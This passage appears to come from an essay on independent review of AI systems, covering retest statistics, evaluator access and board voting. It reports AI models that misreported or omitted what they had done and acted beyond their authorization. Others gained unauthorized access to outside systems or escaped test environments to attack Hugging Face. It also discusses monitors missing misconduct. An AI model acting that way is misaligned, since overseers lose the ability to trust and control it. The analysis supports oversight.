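An AI evaluator faces the same temptation to stop while the figures look good. If Heron's evaluator checked the count after every 400 conversations and ended the test the first time the failure rate was below the limit, a bad model could pass because of a lucky start. Stopping early for failure is harmless by comparison, because Heron's original pass mark allowed four failures in 2,000 conversations and a model with a fifth has failed whenever it occurs. Data monitoring committees similarly often accept weaker evidence to stop for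 harm than for benefit.

An AI developer usually learns that its model has failed, changes the model and submits it for review again. This is unlike a drug trial, where the drug stays the same throughout and the company does not see the interim results.

### Retesting until the system passes

Heron's original benchmark shows how retesting can let an unfit app pass. If a version of the app claims to be human in 0.4 per cent of conversations, twice the limit, it would make this claim eight times on average in a test of 2,000 conversations. But about one test in ten would, by chance, contain four such claims or fewer, and the app would pass. Its chance of failing five independent tests in a row is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so a company that can try five times has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once. With ten attempts the chance is 65 per cent.

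This calculation assumes that the app doesn't improve between attempts and that each test draws new conversations. If the evaluator reused the old ones, the company could train the app to do well on them.

Banning retests would be unfair to good systems, which can also fail by chance. A version of Heron at half the limit would pass its honesty test about 95 per cent of the time. If it had to pass five such tests on different subjects, it would fail at least one 23 per cent of the time. Developers also need a way to show that they have fixed a real fault, as Heron's did.

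The most direct remedy is a larger test. Doubling the test to 4,000 conversations, with the same 0.2 per cent pass mark, would remove most of the advantage of trying again. The unfit version would pass a single test only 2.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of five tests about 11 per cent of the time. The good version would pass a single test 98 per cent of the time.

The board can also tighten the test at each attempt, much as O'Brien and Fleming varied their limits from one look at the data to the next. It might allow an unfit model a 5 per cent chance of passing on the first attempt, 2.5 per cent on the second, 1.25 per cent on the third, and so on. These chances never add up to more than 10 per cent, however many times the developer returns. A good model would still pass, but each retest would need more conversations than the last, which the developer could pay for.

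Reviews and retests don't work if the model has already seen the questions. When OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 100 per cent. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor. For an ethics benchmark, the evaluator could write a large stock of conversations in advance, draw a fresh sample for each attempt and never reuse a conversation that the developer has seen.

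A developer who cannot see what went wrong will struggle to fix it. The evaluator can share the failed conversations and stop using them in tests, but it then needs to write new ones that are equally hard. Otherwise, a higher score on the retest may only mean that the second test was easier.

A developer can fix a model and have it retested quickly, as a recent biosecurity review shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the task. SecureBio delivered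 its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

The outside test evidently led to a change that gave the model a second layer of protection. The public may not have been in much danger before, because all the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Still, a perfect score on the task that exposed the fault is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new one, because OpenAI knew exactly what to correct.

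Recording every attempt makes it harder for a company to hide its failures. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it launched Llama 4. Companies could publish the score they liked and withdraw the rest. The best of 27 scores will look impressive even if the variants are equally good. Leading medical journals addressed a similar problem in 2005, when they began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered publicly before enrolling patients.

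A limit on retests should count attempts by product and intended use, because a company could otherwise restart the count by renaming its model. After three failures, for example, the board could refuse to schedule another test until the developer explains the cause and what it has changed.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to continue without permission, sometimes using outside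 tools and services when that might be unsafe.

On the second problem, OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is an unusually clear case of a developer giving up a finished product because of how it behaved. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its yearly developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*), which was an inconvenient time for the company.

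OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the scores it would have needed to pass. The OpenAI safety report on GPT-6 Astra includes tests in both problem areas, including one of honesty about coding work and one in which the model's search tool is broken. The company may have compared the two models on these tests, but this is only a guess.

Nobody has disclosed who made the decision either, or whether the foundation's Safety and Security Committee took part. The chief executive or his delegate normally decides on releases, but the committee can halt one. Jain explained the decision to the press, but that does not show that she made it. If the company's own staff stopped the model, the case suggests that internal review can work when the findings are bad enough. If the committee stopped it, this would be the most important use yet of an outside check on an AI developer.

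Jain described the model partly by comparison with its predecessor. A rule that no model may behave worse than the last one is easy to explain and keeps standards from slipping. But it makes the standard depend on how well the previous model behaved, and it could penalize a developer for releasing an unusually well-behaved model. A fixed limit avoids both problems, although someone has to justify the number.

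The decision concerned release, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain telling reporters that the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". That is the right principle, because a model that exceeds its instructions could do more damage with an employee's access than with a customer's.

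OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model from the same series, about four weeks later, and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

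GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had got worse, by some measures, at telling users what it had failed to do, a fault that resembles one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may well have been milder or easier to correct, and the model did better on staying within bounds. Without the earlier model's scores, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or whether OpenAI applied a different one. They also do not know how many versions OpenAI tested in between. A public record of attempts would answer both questions.

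### Who may move the bar

OpenAI sets the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, so it can change them. When Astra approached the Critical level, the framework did not yet specify the safeguards a model at that level would need. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it again before any model became Critical. The framework also called for OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached this level.

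OpenAI instead paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set "higher bars" for their security. The largest of these restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

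OpenAI could argue that it raised its standards because it had just learned from a serious incident, and that a company would be less safe if it had to wait for the next yearly review to tighten its rules. It also published a fairly detailed account of the new protections. It reported, for example, that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor.

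Critics object to OpenAI choosing the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had one and wanted to release it. Nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5 per cent was good enough, because no document had set a figure before the test. A data monitoring committee avoids this problem by agreeing its limits before anyone has seen the data. A developer could reasonably be allowed to tighten a limit at any time but required to get the board's consent before loosening one, adding a missing one or ending a pause.

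Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its own standard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that a unilateral promise no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and that it was harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

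The first argument is serious, but its force depends on the purpose of a pause. One company's pause may do little to delay the arrival of dangerous AI anywhere, but it can still stop that company from building something it cannot control, whatever its competitors do. The difficulty of measurement also supports both sides, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has a reason to be more cautious. But the change does at least make the policy honest, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort to anyone relying on it.

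Nine months later Anthropic paused anyway, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued, but Anthropic also suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

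In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This supports Anthropic's earlier view that one company can do little to slow the field. The estimate doesn't measure whether six weeks of extra work will make Anthropic's next model safer, which was the delay's stated purpose.

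As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. Such restrictions on internal use are rare, although this one apparently does not cover the company's other work. Two weeks would be enough for a preliminary outside test but might not be enough for a final report. SecureBio reported its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but its final report took 18. The waiting period also ends after 14 days, whatever the tests have found. To make it a stage gate, Anthropic would have to name the tests that a model must pass during that time and let someone else decide whether it had passed.

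## What reviewers are allowed to see

A review board can judge only what the company lets it see. The board reviewing Heron, the hypothetical companion app, suspected a problem with long conversations only because it could read the transcripts as well as the scores.

### Levels of access

Reviewers' access can range from what any customer can buy to working in the company's office. The level of access determines which claims they can check.

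| What reviewers can see | Ethical claims they can check |
| --- | --- |
| Public product | It treats users as the company promised, for instance by not claiming to be human |
| Unreleased model | It meets the standard before the public can use it |
| Model without its safeguards | Its good conduct comes from the model itself and not only from the filters around it |
| Reasoning records and training details | It is not cheating on tests or hiding its abilities, and its training did not reward conduct that the company forbids |
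| Incident logs | The company finds, counts and fixes failures as it says it does |
| Internal documents and staff | The company's public account matches what its own people know |

Anyone can test a public product, so the company has little control over who does. But a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters if the company's own staff use the same model without the filter.

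Tests without safeguards settle that question, but they can be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise without its safeguards against cyber misuse, and deliberately left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. A board that asks for a model without safeguards needs an evaluator who can contain it.

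Reasoning records, the text a model writes before it answers, can reveal misconduct that leaves no trace in the answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. A developer's answers are useful, but evaluators have to rely on its honesty unless they can inspect the underlying records.

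Reviewers can use training details to explain failures that tests only count. Suppose Heron's developer had rewarded the model for keeping users talking, and users talked longer when they believed the app was human. A reviewer who saw the reward data would expect the app to start claiming to be human again after each fix, but a reviewer who saw only test scores would have no reason to expect this.

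Incident logs may be incomplete even when a company tries to be thorough. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them, but the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these in August while assembling material METR had requested, before METR had read anything, and that they included a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

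Internal documents let a reviewer compare what a company publishes with what it knows. METR (2026), reviewing a section of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it was considerably more definite than the private one.

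No document is likely to record everything, so reviewers also want to talk to staff. An engineer can tell them which warnings the team ignores or which test everyone knows is too easy.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed another section of the August report, on the risk that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

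Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with several claims. The models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. The misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, and Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed any that was both severe and pervasive. If a model tried to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

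METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. A board that read METR's verdict but not its reasoning might rely on that verdict to approve the next model, without realizing that it needed new evidence.

METR saw the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a sound security reason to withhold them, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them, but the omission still made the company look safer to the public than to readers of the internal version.

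This review was fairly light because the reviewers worked only from the internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. An unused veto can still make reviewers cautious, though these reviewers do not seem to have held back much.

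METR had far more access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company and did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

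The lighter October review was published in full, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public version of the deeper review lacks much of its support. This is probably a general problem, because companies most want to withhold the evidence that reviewers can get only through deep access.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, often at its offices and on its computers, but answer to an outside organisation. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such teams "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Altman soon promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

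Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR differs from a banking supervisor because a bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to the companies it assesses, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. METR's blunt reviews suggest that it is not too friendly to criticise Anthropic, but they do not answer the objection about authority, since Anthropic remains free to ignore them.

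The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has tried to set terms for this work. Transluce's *Governance* dates the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. (Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded the Forum and chairs it.) AEF-1 is a checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, which evaluators can also use to disclose the terms they worked under. The Forum followed it with an open letter on 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

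- The company does not own or govern the evaluators, has no other significant business with them, and makes no payment that depends on their findings. They keep full editorial control.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and has a limited time to do it.
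- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding does not depend on its goodwill.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff who do similar work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

More than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run organisations that hope to do the embedding, so they stand to benefit if companies accept the idea. The conditions would also bind them, however.

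Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1. AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators, who may worry that they won't be invited back if they publish a harsh report. A better disclosure form could fix the employment check, but the pressure would remain for as long as companies can choose whether to let evaluators in.

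### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers unnoticed |
| METR | Misconduct during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards good outputs |
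| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect faults such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Some of this access is new and valuable. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), including that training did not reward subversion and that no model attempted it during internal use. An evaluator could not check either of these two claims from a finished model. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

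The terms of OpenAI's pilot with Transluce are much tighter than the Forum's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access and may ask for any non-public information to be redacted. Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Disputes can go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

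The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models in the Hugging Face incident were unreleased, so the public would not learn of a similar fault from Transluce's report. The committee would still learn of it, which makes the rule easier to defend if the committee acts on what it reads.

Apollo's team cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. Some checking is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, but this rule lets the company decide whether to confirm testimony against itself. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

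Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Even Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. None of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Staff are likely to mention a worrying result there long before anyone puts it in a report.

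OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for its key safety claims.

The point about standards is only partly right, because the Forum had published two sets of conditions, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to report on this pilot. But evaluators wrote those conditions themselves, and public authorities have not settled on any. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that the EU's AI Office was still looking for experts to advise it on the subject. The lack of an agreed standard is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access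 two months earlier.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but insists that it falls short of that promise. He is least impressed by Goodfire's role, which looks to him like contract work. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain those limits will become the most useful part of the agreement, because readers might otherwise assume that an inconclusive assessment had found no problems.

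### The DeepMind Health panel

An earlier panel had much more freedom to speak. DeepMind, Google's London AI company, set up a health division in 2016. It worked with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. The hospitals had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In July 2016 DeepMind appointed nine public figures as independent reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament.

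The reviewers could question staff and examine contracts, data protection and product plans. They did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they published a report each year. DeepMind also gave them a budget for their own investigations, and they used part of it to hire a firm to test the security of DeepMind's systems.

Their first report, in July 2017, found only minor security weaknesses but criticised how little DeepMind had done to involve patients and the public at the start. The second, in 2018, rightly asked for more clarity about the division's business model and its relationship with Google's parent company, and rightly warned that it might gain too much market power. In November 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would move into a new division, Google Health, and the panel ended. The company said that a panel designed for a British business did not suit a global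 one.

Good access did not make the panel effective on the issue that caused most concern, the sharing of hospital records. The hospitals had agreed to share the records before the panel existed, and the UK's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law by sharing them. The reviewers could see and say almost anything, but they had no power over what DeepMind did next or whether the panel continued.

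### What OpenAI's staff knew about the Hugging Face attack

Reviewers gain little from a right to see incident reports if nobody writes them. Not For Private Gain has reconstructed what OpenAI's staff noticed between May and July 2026, while the company's models were escaping their test environments and attacking Hugging Face.

In May a team saw the models exchanging messages but did not understand why that mattered. In late June responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but saw no need to stop it. When staff rebuilt a service that the models had crashed in July, they happened to wipe the messages, and the evaluations soon resumed. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

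OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation afterwards, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures or played any part in the decisions to continue.

If the committee relied on managers to pass on whatever seemed important, it would have heard nothing in May, even if nobody hid anything, because the people closest to the problem did not think it was important. A better rule would not depend on that judgement. It could, for example, require a company to report every escape from a test environment to its board within two days, however harmless it looked, and to give the board's staff direct access to the log. This would produce many trivial reports, and a committee of part-time directors could not sort through them without its own staff.

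OpenAI let outsiders investigate after the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how the models behaved. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz compared it with OpenAI's own technical report. He thought OpenAI's account showed little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture, and found METR's far more alarming. But METR's report was about the models. An equally independent account of who at OpenAI knew what, and whom they told, would need access to managers' messages and meeting notes.

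### The costs of access and how to reduce them

Companies have reasons to limit what outsiders see. Every additional person with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and reviewers may work with competing companies. METR worked inside Anthropic until late October and then signed up to assess OpenAI in November. That could worry both companies even if METR leaked nothing on purpose, because people cannot easily forget a good idea. Transcripts may also contain users' private conversations. For an app like Heron, these could be very intimate, and the users never agreed to let a board read them.

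Secure rooms guard against copying. Reviewers work on the company's premises and machines and take nothing away without permission. OpenAI's pilot uses such an on-site environment. But reviewers may not be able to use all their own tools, and a company that controls the computers could see what they search for and perhaps guess which employee tipped them off. The agreement can forbid the company to use its records this way. The company can also remove names from private conversations and let reviewers choose the sample, so that it does not pick the flattering ones.

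Delaying publication works for secrets that become less sensitive over time. If reviewers find that a monitor misses a certain kind of misconduct, publishing immediately could help others exploit the gap, whereas publishing after the company has fixed it would do little harm. The agreement needs a fixed deadline, though, because a company could otherwise protect its reputation by leaving the repair unfinished indefinitely.

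Some evidence will have to stay secret for longer. METR's agreements with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was able to state that nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement reveals almost nothing about a company's trade secrets, and it lets readers see how far they are relying on METR's word.

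Somebody with authority should see the evidence in full. A company may have good reason to keep a document from the public, but it has much less reason to keep it from the board that decides whether a product can go on sale. Heron's review board, for instance, could read all fourteen of the company's incident reports and publish a note that two would remain confidential to protect users and that neither had changed its decision. If the company withheld those two, the board could find the evidence insufficient and keep the app off the market until it saw them.

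## How a board decides and what happens when it objects

After studying the evidence, the members of a review board have to combine their opinions into one decision. The voting rule affects how often they wrongly pass or wrongly stop a system. Whether the company complies depends partly on the board's legal power and partly on the consequences of defying it.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote can be more reliable than any single voter. Suppose five people on the board reviewing Heron, the imaginary companion app, judge independently whether it meets its benchmark. Each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The board reaches the right verdict if at least three of them do:

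- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which members are right. The total is 0.837, so the board is right about 84 per cent of the time. A board of nine such members would be right 90 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic works against members who are usually wrong. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 27 per cent. Even competent members can be wrong this often if a company shows them a misleading selection of evidence, and a larger board is then more likely to reach the wrong decision.

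Condorcet's result also depends on members making their mistakes independently. Heron's developer submitted only short conversations. If all five members had relied on them, all five would have missed the same fault, and their combined vote would have been no more reliable than one member's. Suppose that in half of all reviews the members all reach the same verdict, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that in the other half they judge independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. The majority of a five-member board is then right about 77 per cent of the time, and even an enormous board could not do better than 85 per cent.

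In a discussion, a member who has spotted a flaw can tell the others, but a confident member can also talk everyone into the same mistake. If discussion raised each member's accuracy to 80 per cent but made all five always agree, the board would be right 80 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had voted without talking. A sensible compromise is for members to write down a provisional verdict before they meet. They could also divide up the evidence, with one reading transcripts and another the incident logs, so that they don't all depend on the same document.

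The calculation assumes that the question has a right answer, as it does when members decide whether Heron's failure rate exceeds 0.2 per cent. But when they decide whether a claim to be human during roleplay should count as a failure, they may disagree because they value different things, and a vote settles the matter without showing who was right.

### How many votes to stop a system

A board can require more than a simple majority to approve a system or to stop one. In the table below, a fit system is one that meets the benchmark. Each of the five members again judges independently and is right 70 per cent of the time.

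| Rule | Chance that an unfit system passes | Chance that a fit system is stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five must approve | 0.2% | 83% |
| Four must approve | 3% | 47% |
| Simple majority | 16% | 16% |
| Four must object | 47% | 3% |
| All five must object | 83% | 0.2% |

A simple majority makes a board as likely to stop a fit system as to pass an unfit one, but most of the systems that companies submit may be fit, and then wrongful stops would outnumber wrongful passes. If 90 out of 100 systems are fit, a simple majority would stop about 15 fit systems and 8 unfit ones, so nearly two thirds of the board's objections would be mistaken. Requiring four votes to stop a system would reduce the wrongful stops to about 3, but the board would pass about 5 unfit systems instead of 2. On these figures, a simple majority is the better rule only if wrongly passing a system does at least roughly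 four times as much harm as wrongly stopping one.

For many products, a mistaken approval probably does more harm than a mistaken failure. A company whose app is failed by mistake can ask for another test and lose a few weeks, but users can't get back the months they spent confiding in an app that claimed to be a person. A board could reasonably use different voting rules for different harms, with a simple majority for ordinary faults and four votes to approve anything that might kill people.

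### Absent members and missed deadlines

Even when a board has a quorum, absences can change the result. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can count its majority from all its members or, as Meta's Oversight Board does, only from those present. Suppose five members of a nine-person board attend. Three can approve a system if the majority is counted from those present. If it is counted from all nine, all five must vote in favour, and every absence has the same effect as a vote against. If each member independently judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, the five would then approve a fit system only 17 per cent of the time.

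Members with a conflict of interest have to abstain, so the rules should also specify whether an abstention lowers the number of votes needed.

A board may also fail to answer, so someone has to decide in advance whether silence counts as approval or refusal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plans, unless the agency objects. But it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. An AI board could similarly let a small, easily reversed trial go ahead if it hasn't objected by a deadline, but require a recorded vote before a public launch.

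If a board's silence counts as approval, the review period should start only when the company has handed over everything the board asked for. Otherwise a company could send 2,000 transcripts the day before the deadline. If silence counts as refusal, the company needs protection from a board that never votes, perhaps a right to demand a decision with reasons.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

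The longest record of what happens to non-binding advice comes from the FDA's advisory committees. These outside panels, made up mostly of doctors and scientists, usually meet in public and vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee 22 per cent of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. It was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided, which is reasonable, since a close vote gives an agency much less guidance than a unanimous one.

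*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the advisory committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases (88 per cent). It approved 142 of 147 new drugs after a favourable vote (97 per cent). But after an unfavourable vote it refused 40 of 60 and eventually approved the other 20.

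Zhang and colleagues found the FDA stricter than its advisers, while Daval and colleagues found it more lenient. Much of the difference comes from how long after the vote each study counted approvals. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved only 8 of the 66 new drugs its advisers had opposed. More approvals came later, often when there may have been new evidence. Among drugs the agency did approve, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, so a vote against a drug often amounted to a long delay. The agency seldom asked the advisers to vote again before approving a drug they had opposed, so in most cases they never got to say whether any new evidence answered their objection.

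An 88 per cent match does not show how often the advisers changed the agency's decision. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have persuaded the agency, correctly guessed what it would do anyway, or sat on a committee that the agency had arranged to get the answer it wanted. Arranging such a committee would not be difficult, because half of those who voted between 2017 and 2021 were temporary members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The wording of the question also matters. For two cancer drugs, the FDA asked whether approval should wait for the results of a trial. The advisers voted to wait, and the agency approved both drugs before the results came in.

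A committee's public objections can still have consequences after it is overruled. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it, and three of them resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. The committee could not stop the approval, but its objections probably made the drug harder to sell.

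### The FDA's changes since 2025

The FDA had been consulting its committees less often since well before 2025. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The decline became much steeper under the second Trump administration. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, reports that the agency held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before.

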